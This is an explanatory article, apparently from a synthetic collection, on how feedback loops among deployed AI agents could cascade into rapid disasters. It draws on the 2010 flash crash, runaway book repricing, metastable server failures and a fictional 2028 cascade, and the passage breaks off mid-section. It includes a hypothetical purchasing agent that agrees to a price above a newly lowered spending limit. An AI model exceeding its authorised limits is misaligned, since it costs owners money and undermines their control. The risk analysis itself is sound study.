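# Feedback loops among deployed AI agents as a route to rapid disaster

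## Feedback loops, cascades and where AI agents now deal with one another

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT) run in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and continues. A deployed agent does real work with real accounts, money, code or data, rather than running in a simulation or test. Deployed agents now buy goods, write software and look things up, and some of the information they act on comes from other agents. This raises a question that people used to ask mainly about stock markets, which is whether automated systems could react to one another in ways that cause a disaster within minutes or days, even though none of them aims at it.

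The combined responses of AI agents might cause a disaster even if no agent is malicious or broken and each responds sensibly to what it encounters.

### Agents, loops and cascades

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into a language model, a harness and a scaffold. The language model does the planning. The harness is ordinary software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model. The scaffold is software that gives the model its tools and memory.

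A shopping test from November 2026 shows the loop in operation. Reuters (2026), in *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?*, gave Meta's agent Muse $200 to spend on gifts for five fictional relatives. Muse tried three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from the cosmetics chain Ulta, failed each time, and then completed a purchase at a rival chain, Sephora. A conventional script would typically have stopped with an error message. An agent looks for another way, which makes it useful but also makes it hard to predict how many agents together will respond when something goes wrong. Muse asked for approval before completing purchases, so a person could still refuse, but without that step the loop would run as fast as the software allows.

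Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent changes what another does or knows as a link, so a file that both agents read and write is a link. When links form a circle, they create a feedback loop, in which what agents do changes what they or other agents respond to next.

Most feedback loops are harmless and many are useful. When a room gets too cold, a thermostat turns the heating on until the room warms up, so the disturbance shrinks. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, the disturbance grows. The microphone picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes it louder, the microphone picks up the louder hum, and within a second or so a howl fills the hall. The difference is the gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. The disturbance grows if the gain is above 1 and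 dies out if it is below 1. Turning the amplifier down stops the howl and turning it back up can restart it, so a change in one setting can make a safe loop unsafe.

A cascade is a failure or change that spreads because each affected agent or system affects others. How far it spreads depends partly on coupling, which is how directly and quickly trouble in one system reaches another. Correlated errors, which are mistakes that many agents make together, for instance because they run on the same model, can look like a cascade from outside. If a thousand copies of one agent misread the same date format on the same morning, cutting the links between them would not help, because no copy caused another's error.

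Groups of agents can also go wrong through herding, in which agents copy the visible choices of others instead of relying on their own judgement. The opposite is self-correction, in which a group moves back towards the judgement its members would reach independently. Whether herding or self-correction prevails among language models is an empirical question.

### The flash crash of 2010

A flash crash is a collapse driven by automated systems reacting to one another faster than people can step in. The best-known example began at 2:32 p.m. in New York on 6 May 2010, when worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the markets. A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reported that the program fed in orders at 9 percent of the previous minute's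 trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares against them, which spread the fall to the stock market. Bart Chilton, then a commissioner at the US futures regulator, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that disruption was widespread "within minutes". By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders in the E-mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the depth at the start of the day, and an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Some shares kept falling for several more minutes, but by 3:08 p.m., 36 minutes after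 the selling began, the E-mini had nearly regained its earlier level and most securities had returned to sensible prices.

The market's recovery from the flash crash matters as much as the crash. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders made over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices 60 percent or more away from their 2:40 prices, according to the regulators' report quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. But the companies behind the shares were unharmed, buyers still had a fair idea of what those companies were worth, and exchanges could cancel trades that were clearly in error. Anyone who cites the flash crash as a preview of disaster elsewhere needs to explain which of these conditions would be missing there.

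The five-second halt is the classic example of a circuit breaker, a preset rule that halts or slows automated activity when it passes a limit. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause let traders enter, change and cancel orders, and so started the rally. CME Group was praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline also puts the turn in prices within the same few seconds. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to take in what has happened, so the buying that followed was presumably largely automated. If so, the halt interrupted the loop without returning control to people.

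The fast traders' machines did not malfunction either. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini transaction for that day and the three before it, and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the quiet days. These traders and the other short-term middlemen lacked the capacity to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts; together they never held a net position above 6,000. People still argue about the causes (US prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing deceptive orders that day), but the account of a crash produced by ordinary behaviour has held up well.

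### Where agents meet now

This can happen among AI agents only if a fair number of them deal with one another. Public figures on this are easy to misread. A bot is any automated program that visits a website, so most bot counts are a poor guide to how many agents there are. Even a count of agents reveals little about how often they deal with one another.

**Shopping and payments.** IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reported that Salesforce, which sells shopping agents to retailers, estimated that 20 percent of shopping traffic in the 2026 holiday season would be non-human. That figure includes other automated tools as well as agents. In Salesforce's consumer survey, only 8 percent of respondents had let an AI system buy something for them. CoinTurk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reported that Accertify, a fraud-prevention firm, found agents placing orders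 at 55 percent of the retailers it examined but making well under 1 percent of purchases.

Orders completed by agents are growing rapidly from this small base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the company's own network of merchants, put such orders between 26 and 30 November 2026 at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The figure is better evidence that these orders are increasing than of how many there are, because Forter sells services to merchants preparing for agents and a large multiple of a tiny number may still be small.

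None of this measures how often agents deal with other agents. That could happen whenever a shopper's agent meets a shop's agent, and Salesforce expected one brand in three to have an agent on its website by late November. But Reuters found that Amazon and several other retailers block outside agents altogether. The closest thing to a count of machine-to-machine commerce is a figure that CoinTurk attributes to the data firm Allium: agents made 68.3 million payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in all. That is about nine payments a second, averaging about five cents each. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that Americans spent $17.5 million a minute online at the Cyber Monday peak, so the quarter's agent payments equal roughly thirteen seconds of that spending. The payers were agents, but the total doesn't show whether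 the recipients were too.

**Negotiation.** Good public counts of negotiations between deployed agents are hard to find. The closest evidence is qualitative. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and reported that deliberate coordination between agents was "rare" as of mid-2026. Companies had plenty of agents but had not connected them to one another. When a customer-service system did contain several, one usually handed the case to the next and took no further part, leaving little back-and-forth in which a loop could form. The firms consulted were not a representative sample.

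**Software maintenance.** *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The tools are offered in packages called servers, each with one or more tools. The researchers checked the first month of each server's change history for signs of an AI co-author and found them in 6 percent of the servers new in January 2025 and 62 percent of those new in February 2026. So agents now help to write most of the new servers that other agents will use.

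This link between agents is probably a slow one, and the figure has limits. Co-authorship might mean a few suggested lines or an entire program, and the study counted only new tools, not repairs to old ones. It also found that Anthropic's Claude contributed to 69 percent of the AI-coauthored servers. If Claude tends to overlook a particular kind of problem when writing such code, a great many tools may share the same flaw, and their errors could be correlated.

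**Information markets.** Adobe reported that AI traffic to US retail sites on Cyber Monday 2026 was up 91 percent on the year before. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) explained that this figure counts people who clicked a link in an AI tool, not visits by autonomous agents. A Salesforce analyst said in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* that one shopper in five now begins a search in such a tool. A feedback loop is possible here, since what people buy and write after an AI recommendation can become part of the material behind the next one, but each cycle passes through people, who are slow and do not all agree. Solid figures on how often agents act on other agents' output are as hard to find for news and forecasting as they are for negotiation.

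The numbers suggest that in late 2026 direct dealings between agents were still uncommon in most of the economy but growing fast in some parts of it. This does not show that the risk is small, because a feedback loop needs only a few participants if they act quickly and are closely coupled.

### Who is in a position to stop them

Whether anyone can halt a loop depends on who controls the agents in it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two agents in an interaction share.

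Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. For example, a company whose coding agent hands out sub-tasks to worker agents can change the permissions of all of them or switch them all off. Unplanned links still arise when agents working for different employees work in the same document, calendar or codebase.

Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents to a shared setting, such as a marketplace, and accept a common set of rules. Each organisation can stop only its own agents, so the agreement has to include an emergency brake from the start.

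In open environments, agents meet on the public internet with no central authority over them. An agent may call a tool that a stranger published, or read a price that other agents have just moved. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, already checks its users in to flights and deals with customer-service systems for them on the open web. Reid and colleagues also describe the AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which agents set up a code repository as a contact point for agents elsewhere, then revised its conventions when the exchanges went badly. If a feedback loop forms among agents like these, there may be nobody who both knows about it and can stop it.

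The tiers describe control rather than danger. A hospital group that owns all its agents could do more harm with a badly built feedback loop than a thousand hobbyists' agents could by trading jokes.

### Speed, size and irreversibility

Many loops among agents will be nuisances, such as two programs that email each other all night and run up a bill. Three tests distinguish such a nuisance from a disaster.

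Speed here is relative to how quickly people can respond. They have to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, reach someone with the authority to act, and then act. This may take minutes in a bank's trading room, but it may take two days in a small firm on a holiday weekend, where even a loop that takes an hour per round can easily outpace its owners' response. Reid and colleagues add that volume alone can overwhelm oversight, because a review process designed for human-paced work becomes overloaded when agents generate the cases.

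Size means how many people a failure affects, how much money, and how many systems that others rely on. It depends on gain, coupling and practical details such as spending limits.

Irreversible harm is damage that cannot be undone by restoring data, reversing payments or restarting systems. The flash crash was large and far too fast for humans to respond to, but most of the damage could be undone, and largely was within the hour. Outside finance, too, harm can be fast, large or irreversible without being all three. A corrupted database may halt a whole industry for a day but cause no lasting damage if the backups are good. An agent that sends one patient's file to the wrong address causes permanent harm with a single message, without any cascade.

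## Theory of when a loop grows and when it dies out

The size of a failure depends mostly on the gain of the feedback loop behind it, how fast the loop runs and what can slow or stop it. The same simple arithmetic applies to share prices, web servers and AI agents.

### The arithmetic of gain

Suppose a purchasing agent misreads a stock report and orders 100 units that its owner does not need. Other firms' agents see the supplier's stock fall, take this as a sign of a shortage, and together order 50 units more than they otherwise would. Those 50 lead to another 25, and so on. Each round is half the size of the one before, so the gain, written g, is 0.5. As a multiple of the original mistake, the total effect is

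1 + g + g² + g³ + …

If S is this sum, multiplying every term by g gives the same series without its first term, so gS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − g). At a gain of 0.5, the total is twice the original mistake, or 200 units. At 0.9 it is ten times, and at 0.99 a hundred times.

Small changes in gain therefore matter far more when the gain is near 1. Raising the gain from 0.50 to 0.59 increases the total effect by about a fifth, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 increases it tenfold. Disturbances also last longer as the gain approaches 1. They shrink below 1 percent of their original size after 7 rounds at a gain of 0.5, 44 rounds at 0.9 and 459 rounds at 0.99. All three loops would pass a test that checked only whether disturbances eventually died out.

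If the gain is above 1, the series has no finite sum. Each round is larger than the last until something runs out, such as the supplier's stock or the buyers' money. Similarly, a howling loudspeaker stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches full power. To predict the final size, one has to know what will run out first, which cannot be worked out from the gain alone.

Gain is a property of the whole system rather than of any single agent. In the stock example, it depends on how many agents watch the supplier's stock, how strongly each reacts, and how much stock there is. Doubling the number of agents watching could raise the gain from 0.6 to 1.2 without any change in the agents themselves.

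### Two repricing programs and a book about flies

In the spring of 2011, two Amazon sellers provided an unusually clear example of a gain above 1. In *Algorithmic traders gone wild*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) described how a researcher in his laboratory tried to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, and found two new copies on sale for over a million dollars each. The blog Nanopolitan (2011) gave the exact prices as $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen worked out the cause by checking the page repeatedly.

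Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Multiplying these multipliers gives a gain of about 1.268 per round, so both prices rose by roughly 27 percent a day. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. That is 10.78 times the higher price on the day of discovery, which is the increase that ten rounds at this gain produce.

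The loop had probably been running for much longer. If bordeebook's price had started at around $135, close to its price after the reset, it would have needed about 41 rounds to reach $2.2 million. At one round a day, the prices would have been climbing for about six weeks before anyone in Eisen's laboratory saw them.

Both pricing rules made sense separately. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy and was relying on its good ratings to attract a buyer, so it had to charge more than it would pay to buy the book from someone else. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either program would have set its price only once. Together they were unstable, and any bordeebook markup above about 0.17 percent would have outweighed profnath's discount and made the prices climb.

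On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had noticed. The programs did not check whether a price was reasonable. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reported that a week later bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while another seller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

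Hardly anyone came to harm. Eisen mentioned no buyer at the inflated prices, and when his laboratory first looked, the same page listed used copies from $35.54. A shopper could see that the price was absurd and buy another copy, but an automated buyer with no spending limit might have paid it. The two pricing programs were simple scripts, and an agent built on a language model might well identify $23 million as an implausible price for a book about flies. If so, the gain would fall as the price became less plausible. This safeguard would work less well for errors that stay plausible as they grow, such as a demand forecast that is three times too high.

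### Speed

Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* (2011) noted that the pricing programs seemed to check prices only once a day, which kept the loop from getting completely out of control. If both had updated every ten seconds, the same two rules would have raised the price from $135 to $23.7 million in eight and a half minutes.

Suppose a milder loop has a gain of 1.2 and people need 30 minutes to notice and stop it. If each round takes a day, they can stop it before it has grown by more than 20 percent. If each round takes ten seconds, the loop completes 180 rounds in those 30 minutes, which would multiply its size by 1.2^180, or about 180 trillion. No real account or warehouse could hold that much growth, so the loop must have hit some limit long before anyone intervened.

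Suppose spending caps stop the growth at 1,000 times the original disturbance. The fast loop reaches that limit after 38 rounds, which take a little over six minutes. The damage is the same whether people take ten minutes to react or 30. Training them to react faster helps only if they can do so in under six minutes, but halving the caps halves the maximum damage. In the slow loop, 38 rounds take more than five weeks, so a competent person who checks the accounts once a week could stop the growth in time.

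Slowing a loop down can also let people regain control. If a rule forced these agents to wait ten minutes between rounds, only three rounds would fit into the half hour, and the disturbance would grow by 73 percent. The delay would not change the gain, but how quickly people react would again affect how large the disturbance gets.

### Why large numbers do not cancel a shared mistake

Every loop needs an initial disturbance. One agent's mistake is usually small compared with everything else going on. The mistakes of a million agents largely cancel out if they are independent, but if they are correlated, part of the error remains however many agents there are.

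Let each of N agents make an error with standard deviation σ, a measure of its typical size. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the sum of all the errors contains N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each agent paired with each other agent. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

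σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, the part divided by N shrinks toward zero and ρσ² remains. Suppose ρ is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, because the similarity of different models' errors has to be measured. The average error then has a spread of 0.61σ with ten agents and still about 0.55σ with a million, whereas a million independent agents would bring it down to 0.001σ. The million correlated agents cancel errors about as well as three and a third independent ones.

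Averages of this kind describe everyday errors better than rare disasters. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph, models the rare case. Each agent causes some ordinary harm of its own, and occasionally a common shock, such as a fault in a model that all the agents share, hits every agent at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary harm averages 1 unit per agent per month, and that in 0.5 percent of months a common shock adds 100 units to each agent's harm. Average harm is then 1.5 units per agent per month, but in the worst 1 percent of months it is 51 units, and adding agents does not lower that figure. Without the common shock, a large enough group would see barely more than 1 unit per agent even in its worst months.

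Nagaraj and Lee argue that using different models is only a partial remedy, because agents also respond to one another. If each agent adds to its own behaviour a fraction λ of the group's average behaviour, the average becomes 1/(1 − λ) times what it would otherwise be, which is again the formula for gain. At λ = 0.5, a shared error of 0.55σ becomes 1.1σ.

The same work also proves that if agents defer to one another more when conditions are bad, their behaviour becomes correlated, even if every agent runs on a different model and the shocks that hit them are independent. Buying AI models from ten different suppliers would therefore not protect against this kind of herding. Experiments would have to establish whether real agents do defer more under stress.

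### Thresholds in networks

Gain also determines how far a problem spreads between agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists "network effects" among the main risk factors for groups of agents, meaning that minor changes in the agents or in how they are connected can dramatically change how the whole group behaves. The mathematics of epidemics shows why this can happen.

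In Nagaraj and Lee's simple version, trouble starts at one randomly chosen agent. Each agent is linked at random to an average of c others, and trouble crosses any given link with probability q. An affected agent therefore affects about c × q others. This number, which they call the branching ratio, is the gain of the spread, and the threshold is again 1.

In a network of a million agents with ten links each on average, a problem that crosses 9 percent of links has a branching ratio of 0.9. Incidents are then typically small, affecting about ten agents on average. If the problem crosses 11 percent of links, the ratio is 1.1. According to the standard theory of random networks, most incidents still die out, but about one in six spreads widely and reaches some 176,000 agents. At a ratio of 2, four in five spread widely, and each of those reaches about 800,000 agents. A record of small incidents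 is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the first five incidents may well be minor even when the ratio is just above 1.

Cutting links lowers c, and dividing the agents into separate groups limits how far any one incident can spread. The count of links has to include every kind. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical connections, through which a fault or an attack can spread, from persuasion, in which an agent reads what another has written and is talked into a harmful action. Under a condition they state about how infectious affected agents are, the branching ratios of the two channels add up. If the ratio is 0.7 for technical connections and 0.5 for persuasion, each channel looks safe separately, but the total is 1.2, and an audit that covered only software connections would miss the 0.5 from persuasion.

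Assuming random links can understate the risk that a loop grows. Real networks often have hubs, such as a tool that thousands of agents call, and hubs can let a network cross the threshold at a lower average number of links. Assuming that one contact is enough may overstate the risk, since an agent might ignore a strange claim from one source and act on it only after seeing it in three. Small outbreaks would then die out more easily, but one that did get going could spread abruptly.

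A network model describes who affects whom but not when. Self-exciting models, known as Hawkes processes, add the timing. Each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake triggers aftershocks that trigger their own. If each event directly triggers n others on average, with n below 1, the long-run rate of events is the background rate divided by 1 − n. At n = 0.9, nine events in ten are responses to earlier events.

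Nagaraj and Lee apply such models to several types of agent, each with its own effect on the others. Suppose each event among buyers' agents or sellers' agents triggers, on average, 0.5 further events in the same group and 0.6 in the other. A company that tested only buyers' agents would measure a gain of 0.5 and expect activity to die out. When the two groups deal with each other, each event triggers an average of 1.1 others, so activity grows.

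### Failures that outlast their trigger

The models so far have treated gain as constant, but in many computer systems it rises with load. As a result, a system recovers from a small disturbance but collapses under a larger one of the same kind, and stays down after the disturbance ends. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) called these collapses metastable failures and proposed a common framework for them in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*.

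*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The program sending the requests resends any that go unanswered for four steps. The server clears its backlog after a brief surge in demand, but after a longer surge the backlog keeps growing even though demand has fallen back to 30.

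The server takes four steps to clear a queue of 140 requests. Once the queue is longer than that, every new request goes out at least twice before an answer comes back. The 30 new requests per step then become 60 or more, but the server can handle only 35, and much of that capacity goes to requests it has already answered. The queue keeps growing even after the cause of the surge is removed, because the repeated requests are enough to sustain the growth.

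Operators often run systems close to such a tipping point because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests per second. With a cache (a store of recent answers) that answers 90 percent of requests, the same database can support 3,000 requests per second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database, which may then be too busy to supply the answers that would refill the cache.

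Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 probable metastable failures, using their own judgement where a report was vague. These were a small share of all incidents, but they were serious, and included at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, over about a decade. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. Engineers usually had to cut the load to let the system recover, for instance by rejecting requests. The outages hurt many businesses, but the services in these reports eventually recovered.

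Retries sustained more than half of the failures, even though retrying is an ordinary safeguard. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the standard tools for making systems resilient. AI agents retry too, as Meta's shopping agent did before it went to a rival shop. If thousands of agents did this at once, they would prolong the overload at the first shop and then overload the second.

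Farahbakhsh and colleagues think the underlying cause is a circle of components, each of which would settle down if left alone but upsets another as it does so, rather than the overload that is usually emphasized. They describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down, without the usual pattern of slow responses and little useful work. The repricing programs on Amazon loosely fit this description, since each would have stopped changing its price if the other's had stayed fixed. In the server simulation, the collapse disappears, even without a bigger server, if the client waits longer before each successive retry or if the server handles new requests before repeated ones.

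The cloud engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought they had overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. If he is right, those who deploy AI agents can learn from these fields. Isaacs and colleagues suggest one way to do so: combining queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to predict when a system becomes vulnerable. This works best if the components behave in known ways. A retry rule is a few lines of code, but an agent's response to a failure may depend on the wording of the error message.

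### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general account of how sensible parts can together produce a disaster in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow argued that two features together make serious accidents all but inevitable. One is interactive complexity, in which small failures combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot understand at the time. The other is tight coupling, in which each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack to pause or improvise. A nuclear plant has both features, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely brings down another.

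Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should be in charge of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, because there is no time for anything else. Agents that belong to many owners and react within seconds would make this dilemma acute, since no one has central control and people on the spot have no time to investigate.

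Perrow's critics replied that some organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, run complex and tightly coupled operations for years with few serious accidents. They also complained that complexity and coupling are hard to measure, which makes it easy to classify a system as dangerous after it has failed. His account is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for risks than for estimating how likely an accident is. It also suggests caution about safeguards, because each one is another component that can interact with the rest.

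### The missing number

All of these models depend on quantities that someone would have to measure. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and did not calibrate any of them to a real deployment or market. They say that estimating such quantities, including how strongly trouble spreads between agents, is an unsolved problem. Their theorems establish what would follow if agents behaved as assumed, but not how likely it is that a population of working agents is above the threshold or near it.

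Measuring the gain would be difficult even with good data, because records of correlated errors can look much like records of a cascade. A clearer test would be to disturb one agent deliberately and count the responses of the others, which is easy in a laboratory but hard to justify in a hospital's purchasing system. The result might also soon be out of date, because an update to a widely used model could change overnight how thousands of agents react. A gain measured under light load may also not predict the gain under heavy load.

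Eisen could calculate the gain of the book-pricing loop to several decimal places because the prices were public and both programs followed fixed rules. AI agents rarely follow fixed rules, and the data needed to calculate the gain of their loops is rarely public.

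## Expert analyses and scenarios of agent cascades ending in disaster

Without a measured gain for deployed agents, people who warn of a disaster have to argue from analogy and from imagined scenarios. Their argument has five steps:

1. Agents act on each other's output.
2. In some conditions the gain of the resulting loop is above 1.
3. The loop runs faster than people can respond.
4. The agents control things that matter.
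5. Nobody can undo the result.

A disaster of this kind needs all five conditions. The book-pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices with a gain well above 1, but they only made two copies of one book absurdly expensive.

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) opens with a fictional example of how such a disaster might unfold. In July 2028, a minor bug hits a company that manages traffic for many large internet services. Agents at those services start up servers at other cloud companies. Agents there interpret the flood of requests as a possible attack, so they lock out new customers and slow down existing ones. Firms with their own servers switch to them, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Millions of self-driving cars that depend on the cloud pull over and block ambulances.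 Meanwhile, small investors' agents try to profit from the market's swings and start chasing one another. Hundreds of people die before a shutdown of all markets and a huge effort by technicians restore some order.

Every agent in the story does its job. In most of the story, trouble spreads in one direction, from the cloud to the power grid and the roads, and doesn't feed back to the cloud. Only the trading agents clearly form a loop, by reacting to one another's actions. A one-way chain can do great harm, but it ends when there are no more systems for it to reach. It would become a loop if, for example, the blackouts knocked out more servers.

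### Agents acting on each other's output

Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to interact more often as competition pushes firms to adopt them. They argue that agents that act on their own and adapt have an advantage over fixed systems and over systems that wait for a person. They write that groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025, but that some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to military commanders.

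Reid and colleagues mention pricing systems, from vendors such as Revionics, that change a retailer's prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. They also mention Tesla's Autobidder, which bids in the electricity market on behalf of a large battery in South Australia. These systems do not necessarily use language models, but they show that firms are willing to let software react to markets that other software also influences.

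In other cases, agents still deal with people. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but people respond on the suppliers' behalf. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates by phone and email, mostly with human carriers. The businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted also limit their customer-facing agents to tasks such as extracting information from documents or answering questions from a handbook, because they fear for their reputations and some of them answer to regulators.

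In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more general reason to expect slow change. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from a new technology. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around them. If they are right, the abilities of the latest agents are a poor guide to how many agents will be interacting in five years.

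This argument works better for organisations than for individuals. A hospital has committees that can refuse a new system, but as Reid and colleagues point out, someone who installs an agent such as OpenClaw at home needs nobody's permission. That agent may then become a customer of a firm that has been very careful with its own agents. Slow adoption also does less to prevent unplanned links, such as those between agents that respond to the same price.

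### A gain above 1

Hammond and colleagues treat a group of agents as a dynamical system, which is a set of quantities that change over time according to rules. These quantities are the agents' actions, the state of their surroundings and, if the agents learn, their strategies. Each learning agent has to adapt to others that are adapting to it. For example, a single agent using a simple learning method called Q-learning will settle on the best strategy under modest conditions, but several such agents with partly conflicting goals may cycle through strategies and never settle.

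Hammond and colleagues also cite mathematical work on chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. In some of these models, chaos becomes the norm as the number of agents grows. This shows that groups of learning programs can be unstable, but cycling and chaos are different from growth, and an unpredictable system can stay within safe limits. They knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems of the time, and they acknowledge that most of the research has used small, abstract games with simple learning programs.

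Reid and colleagues give the more everyday example of a market such as energy or insurance, where a few sellers offer much the same thing and agents shop for households. When one seller cuts its price slightly, large numbers of agents switch to it at once. The surge in demand may lead that seller to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. Hammond and colleagues think such synchronised moves could become much stronger if a handful of AI models make the decisions for a vast number of apparently different agents.

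Suppose three electricity retailers each have 300,000 households and have bought power in advance for that number. If every household's agent always picks the cheapest tariff, a cut of one dollar a month could bring one retailer 600,000 new customers for whom it has bought no power. If wholesale prices were high that week, supplying them could bankrupt it. Most human customers would not notice a saving of a dollar. The prices in this example cycle rather than climb without limit as the book prices did, because any seller that raises its price loses its customers. Whether the swings get wider or narrower depends on how strongly the sellers react.

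Ordinary friction could keep the gain below 1. Exit fees and fixed-term contracts discourage households from switching every day, and owners can tell their agents to ignore small savings. Somebody also pays for the computation each time an agent plans a step, so a loop that achieves nothing should eventually exhaust a budget or produce a bill that someone questions. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an outside service. Each agent uses the service freely, the allowance runs out early and all the work stops. They present this as a failure, but it also shows how a budget can stop a runaway process.

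The cost of computation is a good restraint on agents that exchange many messages and accomplish little, but a weak one on agents that can move a lot of money with a single decision. An agent may need no more computation to place a $1 million order than a $10 one. Spending limits are meant to address that problem, but a group of agents can still spend a lot when each has a low limit. For example, 100,000 agents with limits of $200 each could spend $20 million on the same product in one morning without any of them exceeding its limit.

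Limits can also fail for mundane reasons. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent whose owner lowers its limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one.

### Faster than people can respond

Feedback loops can also be slow. Hammond and colleagues mention military conflicts and ecological disasters as other results of feedback. They attribute the speed of flash crashes to competition, which forces trading firms to use programs that act much faster than their human supervisors, and they expect more instability wherever agents are similarly fast. A few fast agents might be enough to cause this instability, because in some mathematical models a small number of fast parts makes a mostly slow system jump suddenly. Hammond and colleagues caution that it is not always clear how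 well such models fit real cases.

According to Reid and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, finds that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail and that interactions between agents introduce further risks. These findings support the claim that oversight becomes harder, but they do not establish that a fast cascade is likely.

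The simplest safeguard is human approval, which might slow each round of a loop to hours or days. Reid and colleagues list approval as a possible control for high-value or irreversible transactions, but note that it makes a system slower and harder to expand.

Some people doubt that firms will keep requiring approval, because a firm that waits may lose business to a rival whose agents buy without asking. Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to encourage tighter control instead, because a poorly controlled agent makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Much depends on who bears the losses from those mistakes. A firm whose agent orders the wrong parts bears the loss itself and has a strong reason to fix the agent. In a cascade, most of the loss may fall on other people, as it does with pollution, which gives the firm less reason to slow down.

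People who are asked to approve an agent's action also see only their own part of what is happening. A householder whose agent proposes a cheaper electricity tariff accepts it as a good deal, with no way of knowing that 600,000 other households are doing the same. But waiting for each household's approval would still spread the switching over several days, which might give the retailer time to withdraw the offer.

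### Control of things that matter

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) warn, as a leading example, that a mistake in a decentralised power grid run by AI could cause a widespread blackout and bring society to a halt. One of their two scenarios concerns a smart grid, in which trading agents might herd, collude without an explicit agreement or interact chaotically. The other concerns social welfare, where interacting agents might end up giving people an implicit social score. They count both slow damage and sudden catastrophe as systemic risks, so only part of their work bears on rapid disasters.

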